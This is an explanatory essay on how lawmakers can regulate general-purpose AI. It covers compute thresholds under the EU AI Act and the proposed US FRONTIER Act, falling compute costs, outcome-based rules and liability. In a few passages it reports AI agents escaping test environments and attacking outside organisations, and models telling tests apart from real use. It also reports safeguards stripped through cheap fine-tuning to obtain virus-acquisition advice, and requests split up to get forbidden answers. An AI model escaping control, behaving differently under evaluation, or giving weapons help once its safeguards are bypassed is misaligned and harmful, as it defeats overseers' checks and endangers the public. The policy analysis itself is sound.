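# Writing rules for general-purpose AI before its capabilities exist: what must be measured, validated and secured

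## Why general-purpose AI is hard to write rules for

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software, answering a medical question, describing a photograph, or operating a computer for someone. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A developer trains one very large model on text and other data, and thousands of other firms then adapt it to their own purposes. Most earlier AI was task-specific. For example, a bank trained a system on past loans to predict which applicants would repay, and the system could do nothing else.

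Lawmakers in Europe and the United States want binding rules for general-purpose AI, but they have to write them before anyone knows what the next models will be able to do. Some proposals would regulate models by size, some would ban particular results, and some would make companies manage their own risks. Others would build revision dates into the law, or have governments develop expertise or approve models before release. The EU based its first AI bill on the way governments make other products safe.

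### How product rules normally work

Most product safety rules depend on the regulator knowing what the product is for, how it can hurt someone in that use, and which test will show whether a given unit is safe enough. This is easy with car brakes, which exist to stop the car. The danger is that they stop it too late, and an inspector can measure the stopping distance from a fixed speed. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026) describes less visible conditions that such rules also depend on in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. American law requires the registration of cars and medical devices, so the government knows they exist. Regulators and researchers can buy one, take it apart and test it, and published science helps them predict how it will behave.

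Task-specific AI fitted this pattern fairly well, and the European Commission followed it in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which based duties on how a system was used and the risks of that use.

The usual process for writing product rules fits a general-purpose model badly at every step. The model has no single purpose, and its developer cannot list the uses customers will find for it. Nor can anyone list its hazards by inspecting it. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model (trained it further on a small set of examples) on insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Engineers can trace an aircraft autopilot's failure to code that a person wrote, but they mostly can't do the same for a large AI model. Without a purpose or a list of hazards, the regulator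 has no obvious test to set. It also can't buy the product and take it apart, because companies keep their most advanced models on their own servers and protect the methods as trade secrets.

### Four differences from task-specific AI

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) identify four differences between the two kinds of AI: generality, difficulty of evaluation, new legal concerns and a long supply chain. To illustrate these, suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, a bank uses the same model to recommend decisions on loans, and a police force uses it to turn officers' recordings into written reports.

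Generality makes rules hard to write because these uses go wrong in unrelated ways. The hospital's summary might omit a drug allergy. The bank's recommendations might disadvantage one ethnic group. The police report might contain an invented detail that later reaches a court. Task-specific systems for hiring, credit and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover them. The three uses of the general model share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that lawmakers who target the model itself end up regulating those properties, because they are easy to measure, and that the rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

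General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. The developer of a loan-prediction system can hold back some past loans and count how often the system predicts their outcomes wrongly. This test has a clear target, covers the situations the system will meet, and is repeatable. A general model is not trained specifically for lending or medical notes, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. A good score is weak evidence of how the model will handle the allergy. Results also change with the wording of the instructions and with any fine-tuning by the hospital's supplier. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, but much of that harm depends on what others later do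 with the model.

General-purpose AI also raises new legal concerns. A model that produces fluent text and images can infringe copyright, defame people, or clone a voice for fraud. It may also help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. Each area has its own doctrines, experts and tolerance for risk. Copyright lawyers argue case by case about fair use, whereas officials who control dangerous pathogens take a precautionary approach. Wang and colleagues doubt that one overarching AI policy can serve all these areas.

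A long supply chain also makes it hard to assign responsibility for general-purpose AI. Before a hospital uses a model to summarize patient records, one firm may have fine-tuned it on medical language and another may have built it into the records software. If a summary omits an allergy and the patient dies, a court has to decide who is liable. Defendants are usually liable only for harm they could foresee, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. American product law also shields the supplier of a sound component unless that supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. That rule works when a court can tell the component from the product, but nobody can cleanly separate an original model from the changes made by fine-tuning.

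Wang and colleagues conclude that rules should generally target uses and consequences, and should rely on technical features of models only as a last resort. Hadfield starts from much the same facts but thinks the base model may need regulating too, just as governments regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it. The two positions are fairly close, since Wang and colleagues accept technical rules where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Hospitals, banks and police forces are good cases for regulating uses, because each already has a supervisor who understands the setting. Bioweapons are a good case for examining the model itself, because hospital inspectors and bank examiners have no reason to check what else the software can do.

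### The pacing problem and two dilemmas

Legislators must decide when to write a rule as well as what to aim it at. Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the complaint that law moves more slowly than the technology it governs. For example, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and legislators added requirements for generative models in the last stages. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, five years after the Act was proposed.

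By then, a case had already arisen that the Act did not clearly cover. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that in October 2026 the Commission questioned the two companies about incidents caused by their AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. Agents from several developers had attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Some lawyers argued that the Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. That interpretation may well be challenged in court.

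The United States has no equivalent federal statute. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress has several bills but no consensus on which ideas should become law.

A faster legislature would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms and customers have come to rely on it and it is hard to change. When a pattern of missing allergies shows up in patient records, for example, the hospital may already have retrained its staff around the tool and let the old procedure lapse. General-purpose AI has both problems at once. Hundreds of millions of people already depend on it, which makes it hard to steer, and each new model brings abilities whose effects nobody has yet seen.

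The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, which is about losing the power to steer a technology, the evidence dilemma is about the risk of acting on a guess. The evidence arrives slowly because abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, tests before release don't reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and developers have reasons to keep what they know private. Governments can't simply defer to the experts either. Hadfield notes that of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI threatens human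 existence, while Yann LeCun thinks the idea ridiculous.

Even a careful assessment can become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In October, the EU's technology commissioner cited incidents in which developers had lost control of their agents. These incidents do not refute the February judgment, which concerned a more serious loss of control with no clear way to regain it. But a legislator who had read that judgment as a reason to wait would have faced them within eight months.

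### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers can choose from four broad kinds of rule. A prescriptive rule requires a specific design or step, such as a filter against sexual images of real people in every image generator. An outcome-based rule states the result to reach or avoid and leaves the means to the company. A management-based rule requires a company to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling risks, and the safety frameworks that AI developers publish are plans of this kind. A planned adaptive rule includes a schedule for gathering evidence and revising the rule. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends something similar for public bodies, with reviews every three or six months, but has not tested it. Lawmakers can combine these kinds of rule and can limit any of them to the largest models, usually by setting a threshold for training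 compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Measurable, validatable, securable

Whichever kind they choose, the rule will refer to something, such as a capability, a risk or a safeguard. Whether the rule works depends heavily on three properties of that thing.

- It is **measurable** if someone can give it a defined, repeatable value that tracks what the rule cares about.
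- It is **validatable** if someone other than the developer can establish whether a claim about the system holds in real use.
- It is **securable** if people can keep it in the place and form that the rule assumes. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, have to stay where thieves can't get them, and nobody must be able to alter the test records.

Suppose a parliament enacts one sentence: no model may give substantial help in making a biological weapon. Hardly anyone would object to the aim.

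The imagined law first needs measurement, because "substantial" has to mean substantial compared with something, perhaps a search engine, a textbook or a friend with a biology degree. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, and released them with added safeguards. Under the imagined law, nobody could say whether those releases were legal. It also remains hard to tell how far a lack of materials and laboratory skill would still stop a novice with good instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that AI could do damage in two different ways, by bringing beginners up to a dangerous level or by helping to discover pathogens more lethal than any now known. A trial with beginners would not test whether a model could help discover new pathogens.

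Even if scientists agree on a good measure, a regulator may have to rely on the developer to apply it. A careful company and a careless one could then both report that their models fall below the limit, and the regulator could not tell them apart. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They also find that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so even an honest company may be reporting how its model behaves when it recognises a test.

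Finally, even if outside experts correctly confirm that a model is below the threshold with its safeguards on, their finding may not apply to the model as people use it. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. A thief who copies the weights can do the same. Even on the company's own servers, users sometimes get forbidden answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

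Other kinds of rule create different burdens. Under a management-based rule, a regulator can start with the company's plan instead of a number, so measurement matters less at first, but someone still has to check that the plan works and that the company follows it. A compulsory filter is easy to verify during an inspection, but it depends almost entirely on nobody removing it.

### The rules as of December 2026

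As of 5 December 2026, the EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, a power it has held since 2 August (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Two voluntary codes accompany the Act, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Connecticut has adopted narrower provisions (Tam, *United States*). The federal government has only voluntary measures, a June 2026 order on government review of models before release and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord,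 Executive Orders*, 2026). Other federal measures are still proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the planned Human Control Over AI Act (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Three House members have published an outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill under the same name. Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

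## Rules triggered by computing power, spending or company size

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable general-purpose models have so far mostly used numerical thresholds to identify them. The EU's AI Act has a threshold for the training compute of a single model. California's SB 53 combines compute with a company's yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act bill in the US House of Representatives adds spending on AI. Lawmakers use these numbers as easily observed proxies for whether a model could help cause serious harm.

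### The case for counting compute

A developer knows the training compute before the model exists. To train a large model, it has to reserve chips months ahead, and the total compute depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed in practice, a run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At two dollars per chip per hour, the run costs roughly $140 million. So a regulator can tell the developer to prepare its tests and security before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will do.

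The cost also keeps small developers below the threshold, so the rule doesn't need to define "small". A university laboratory is unlikely to spend $140 million on one training run, so a threshold at that level wouldn't cover it. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act on these grounds, as a targeted bill for a handful of companies.

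Models trained with more compute also tend to score higher on standard tests, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute "a useful proxy" for capability. Governments also have a practical reason to act at the training stage. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). A government can find a data centre full of chips, but it would struggle to find every small cluster that could run a stolen copy.

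The case is weaker when someone other than the developer has to check the number. Many companies don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The EU's threshold lies between the two. A regulator can use an outside estimate as a reason to question a developer, but needs the developer's records to prove a violation.

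### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as at 27 July 2026) gives two ways for a model to enter this class. A model belongs if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials are to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. It also belongs if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

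Once a model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), officials presume that it has high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, explains that under the Commission's guidelines a provider can dispute this by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The company must show that a model above it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, while the Commission must show that a model below it does.

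Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. On paper, the EU has a remedy for each way the threshold can go wrong. A provider can rebut the presumption if the threshold catches a harmless model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold misses or change the threshold by delegated act.

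### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, sets several numerical thresholds and contains no rebuttable presumption. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
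| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verifier |

The drafters closed some obvious loopholes. The threshold of 10^26 operations counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the first training run. The revenue and spending figures include a company's affiliates, so a firm can't escape the rules by putting its research in a subsidiary. Spending counts regardless of how the company records it in its accounts.

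A company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework, even though its model could still escape or be stolen. All the tiers also depend on computing power, because a company enters even the lowest one only after passing 10^26 operations.

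### Getting the same ability with less compute

Developers can reach a given ability with far less compute than it first took. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a very capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an existing model, or use much more compute when the model answers questions. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

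Distillation also takes little compute, for a similar reason. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the training compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the compute a developer adds to an earlier model, but it does not mention the compute used to train a separate teacher. A company could pay for access to a rival's model, collect millions of answers, train a student on them and stay well under 10^26.

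Inference, the computing a model does to answer a question, is even harder for a threshold to capture. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they reply, and a user can also ask for a hundred attempts and keep the best one. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, such methods cut the training needed for an ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. Every compute threshold the paper surveys counts training, and none attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends adding inference to the measure. It's hard to see how a law would do that in advance, because users decide after release how long a model works on each question. Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous results need huge amounts of inference, they may also need large data centres, which governments can already watch.

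OpenAI's models show how loose the link between training compute and ability has become. GPT-5, the later and stronger model, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to the title of a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. OpenAI started from a smaller model and focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, both models were under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But the estimate could easily be too low by a factor of two, in which case GPT-4.5 was above the threshold and GPT-5 may have been below it.

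### How fast a threshold goes stale

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run ten times smaller can match an earlier one after log 10 / log *r* years. If *r* is 3, that is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. So if a law sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, about two years later it would miss a 10^25 run that produced the same ability as a 10^26 run did when the law passed.

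A threefold fall is at the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of between about three and four times a year. Ho's best guess, from February 2026, is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works and which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. Across score levels, the weighted average was about 60 times a year and the median was 16.

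| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for a 10^25 run to match an earlier 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Barnett, low end | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 7 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | just under 7 months |

These rates should be treated with some caution. Ho calls the error bars "almost comically wide" and says researchers who fit a line through a handful of models have got results as implausible as a 30,000-fold gain per year. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a steady tenfold yearly gain would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, though the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text written by other models,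 and says some improvements help more in larger runs. In one experiment he cites, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger.

Both explanations matter for thresholds. If improvements favour large runs, small runs catch up more slowly than the headline rate implies. If much of the gain comes from copying stronger models, a company has to train the stronger model first, and a threshold would catch that company even if it missed the copiers. But Ho's estimate predates November 2026, when OpenAI published measurements suggesting that its progress had sped up during the year. About one to two years seems a reasonable lifetime for a fixed compute threshold meant to catch a particular ability.

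The EU's figure of 10^25 operations dates from 2023. At the cautious rate, the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years, so an ability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 4 × 10^23 now. At the chip prices used above, the training cost would fall from $14 million to about $500,000.

### What happened to the EU's figure

European governments argued for a higher threshold for much of this time. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a 2025 lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than the law was meant to cover. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio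 was among the experts who supported a revision.

In February 2026 an internal Commission list made reviewing the threshold one of the year's priorities, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The list set aside work on the criteria for designating models individually, which the Commission would use to bring a strong model that used little compute under the rules. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, and tens of models were about to pass 10^25, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

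The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no change to it in his summary of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states and the Commission discuss the Act. He also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute.

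The 10^25 threshold covered only a handful of models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, when negotiators settled on it. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, and another 22 that might be. That list stops around mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, on the website of the research organisation GovAI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

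Many models will probably cross the American threshold too. The first known model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. That May, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

### One number, two purposes

Many people want the EU to raise its threshold of 10^25 operations, but the arithmetic suggests lowering it if the law has a different purpose. If the law is meant to keep watch on the newest and least understood models, the threshold is too low, because it now covers dozens of models that are no longer near the frontier. If the law is meant to catch a particular ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the threshold is too high, and more so each year, because smaller training runs can now produce abilities that once took a large one.

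Legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call this problem "governance misspecification." *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024) describes rules in which lawmakers use a proxy to serve an underlying purpose, and the proxy then stops serving it because of careless drafting or a change in technology. They borrowed the idea from AI research, where engineers reward a system for something measurable and the system learns to produce it without achieving the result they wanted.

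A well-known example comes from American gun law, which defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun, but the trigger resets between shots, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that the definition didn't cover bump stocks. The rule's wording and purpose hadn't changed, but a new device fell within the purpose and outside the wording.

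One developer might design a training run to finish at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the American threshold, while another might end up there simply because training has become more efficient. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That goes too far if the purpose is to find out which companies are training the largest models, because compute is still a fair way to do that. It is a poor way to judge how risky those models are, and lawmakers seldom say which purpose they have in mind.

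### A threshold that can only go up

The EU can raise or lower its threshold through delegated acts. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, also mentions only increases. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

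The Under Secretary could only keep or raise the threshold, even if the criteria for that decision called for lowering it. The criteria are to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose the bill passes and, in 2027, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations turns out to give serious help with a chemical weapon. Its developer is covered. By the first review, in 2029, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce the same ability at Ho's rate of ten times a year, for a little over a million dollars at the prices above. At three times a year, it would take about 10^25 operations. Either way, an official following the criteria would want a lower threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to set one.

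There is a good reason not to let officials lower the threshold. Otherwise an agency could extend its authority to companies that Congress meant to leave out, and small developers would have to plan for that. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. In May 2025 Epoch counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations. Barnett, discussing a ban on large training runs, which would be much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, accepts that a threshold must come down as less compute suffices to train a dangerous model. He also thinks the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough.

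A power to lower the threshold would help for a few years at most. A power like the Commission's, to designate an individual model based on evidence of what it can do, would probably help more, because it would not also bring hundreds of other models under the rules. The tiers in the American bill provide no way to do this.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers regulate large AI developers as businesses. The rules would apply to a company because of a feature such as its total spending on AI research and development, and would cover its activities generally. They argue that much of the risk arises outside any single released model, for instance in how a company protects its research secrets or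 uses unreleased models internally. Bank supervision is similar, since examiners look at the whole bank as well as at particular loans.

If the rules applied to companies based on their total spending, a company couldn't avoid them by training five models at 9 × 10^25 operations each, or by shifting effort from training to inference, because the money would still count. Total spending is also fairly easy to audit, and it changes less abruptly than model design does.

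The main objection is that a company's spending is a poor guide to what people elsewhere can do with its results. Someone who downloads a published model and fine-tunes it with 1% of the original compute is not a large entity, and neither is a small firm that distils a rival's model. Defenders can reply that a dangerous ability usually appears first at one of the big spenders, which gives everyone else some warning. At Ho's rate that would be about a year's warning, and only if the big spender looks for the ability and tells the government. A spending threshold could also wrongly cover a bank or carmaker that spends a billion dollars on AI for its own use without training anything near the frontier.

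The FRONTIER Act avoids that last problem by applying its spending test only to companies that have done a 10^26-operation run, but this gives up part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. A large developer's safety framework must cover each of its frontier models, defined as those above 10^26 operations. If a company with $20 billion of AI spending released its strongest model yet after a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, the framework wouldn't have to cover it.

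### Capability and reach

Lawmakers could also base rules on capability itself instead of proxies for it, or on how many people depend on a model. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published six outside studies to help the Commission classify general-purpose models. One covers training compute thresholds, another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and a third treats a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. As of July 2026, compute was still the only basis for the presumption in Article 51.

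Capability is the closest of these to what the law is meant to address, and Article 51 already allows for it. But the developer has to train the model first, and then somebody has to choose the tests and run them well. A compromise would be to use something that developers already record during training. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies share their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR. Speaking personally, the employee thought this much better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

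Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Companies also split text into tokens differently and use different data, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable.

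A model of ordinary ability can pose a risk because of its reach, and no compute threshold would single it out. For example, if hospitals across Europe used one to summarise patients' notes, a common mistake could do widespread harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* prints beside the article, includes a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach. Under Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, officials presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Those users are easy to count, but only after release, when the hospitals would already have installed the software.

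## Rules about outcomes, uses and liability

Compute thresholds become outdated because they refer to one way of building AI, and developers keep finding others. Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating outcomes instead. For example, a law could forbid hospitals from giving a patient any drug that the patient's records list as an allergy. The law would apply whether a general-purpose model, an older program or a clerk had summarised the records, and it would not need amending when the software changed.

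### The case for regulating results

Rules of this kind are ancient. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) point out in *Performance-Based Regulation*, their account of a workshop of regulators and researchers, that the Code of Hammurabi required builders to make a house's walls solid and let them choose the method. Modern versions often set limits, such as how much of a pollutant a factory may emit, and let the owners decide whether to fit a filter, change fuel or redesign the process.

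Outcome rules save money by letting firms choose how to meet them. Suppose two factories can each filter out pollution for $100 a tonne, but one of them could remove it for $30 a tonne by changing fuel. A law that requires filters makes that factory waste $70 a tonne. Coglianese and his co-authors add that outcome rules can cope with new technology and new hazards in ways that rules about equipment generally can't.

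Both advantages look valuable for general-purpose AI. A ban on giving real help to someone making a biological weapon would cover a model trained with 10^24 operations as well as one trained with 10^27. Each company would also look for the cheapest effective safeguard for its own systems, which it knows far better than any official. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, considers well-crafted performance standards often more effective and efficient than rules that fix the design.

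### Permissionless innovation

Some people who prefer to regulate results think governments need few or no new AI rules because existing law already forbids the harms. They call their view "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer set it out in a 2014 book of that name while at the Mercatus Center. He argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that governments should step in beforehand only when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Otherwise, he argued, governments should deal with problems as they appear.

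Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors must show that a product is safe before they sell it. He thinks a policy built around worst cases prevents the best cases, a loss nobody notices because the products never exist. His main example is the internet, where Americans could start a website or an online shop without asking for a licence.

On this view, a bank that uses a model to recommend loans already has to obey discrimination law, and a hospital is already liable for malpractice. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud. The argument is strong for cases like these, and it fits Wang and colleagues' preference for rules about uses. Even the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with tiers for large developers, would keep in force generally applicable laws and rules about particular uses.

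Rules about uses are weaker when the user doesn't care about punishment. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment at MIT in which participants asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then removed its safeguards with about $200 of fine-tuning, and it gave step-by-step advice. The three law professors acknowledge that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a bioweapon. But a law against releasing viruses does little to deter someone planning a massacre, and it applies too late to protect the victims. Arbel, Tokson and Lin conclude that governments should regulate AI as a technology, including during development, as well as its uses.

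Thierer's exception for serious harm could cover this case. If it does, the two sides disagree mainly about who must produce evidence of danger, and how much, before the government may act.

### Who supplies the content of a law

Much of the existing law that Thierer relies on consists of standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care. The law professor Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit or a threshold of 10^26 operations, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, by judging whether what someone did was reasonable.

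An outcome-based law can take either form. In an example from the 2003 workshop report, a regulator could require that plants beside a railway line stay at least three feet from the track, which is a rule. The regulator could instead require that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, and settle disputes about individual plants later.

Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies one. So a rule is worth writing when people will use it often. Suppose officials spent $20 million working out a precise test for dangerous biological help, and the test saved a developer $200,000 in lawyers and experts at each release. It would pay for itself after 100 releases. A speed limit is applied to 100 drivers in a few minutes, but frontier developers could take years to make 100 releases, and the test might be out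 of date by then. On cost alone, standards look like the better fit for frontier AI.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Under a standard, a developer has to predict how a court will rule, and lawyers mostly base such predictions on past cases, which may be few. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the vast majority of tort cases (civil suits over injury or damage) end in dismissal or settlement, so almost none set a precedent. It could therefore take a long time to learn what a duty of reasonable care for frontier models requires.

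### When liability works better than regulation

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, while safety regulation sets requirements in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better.

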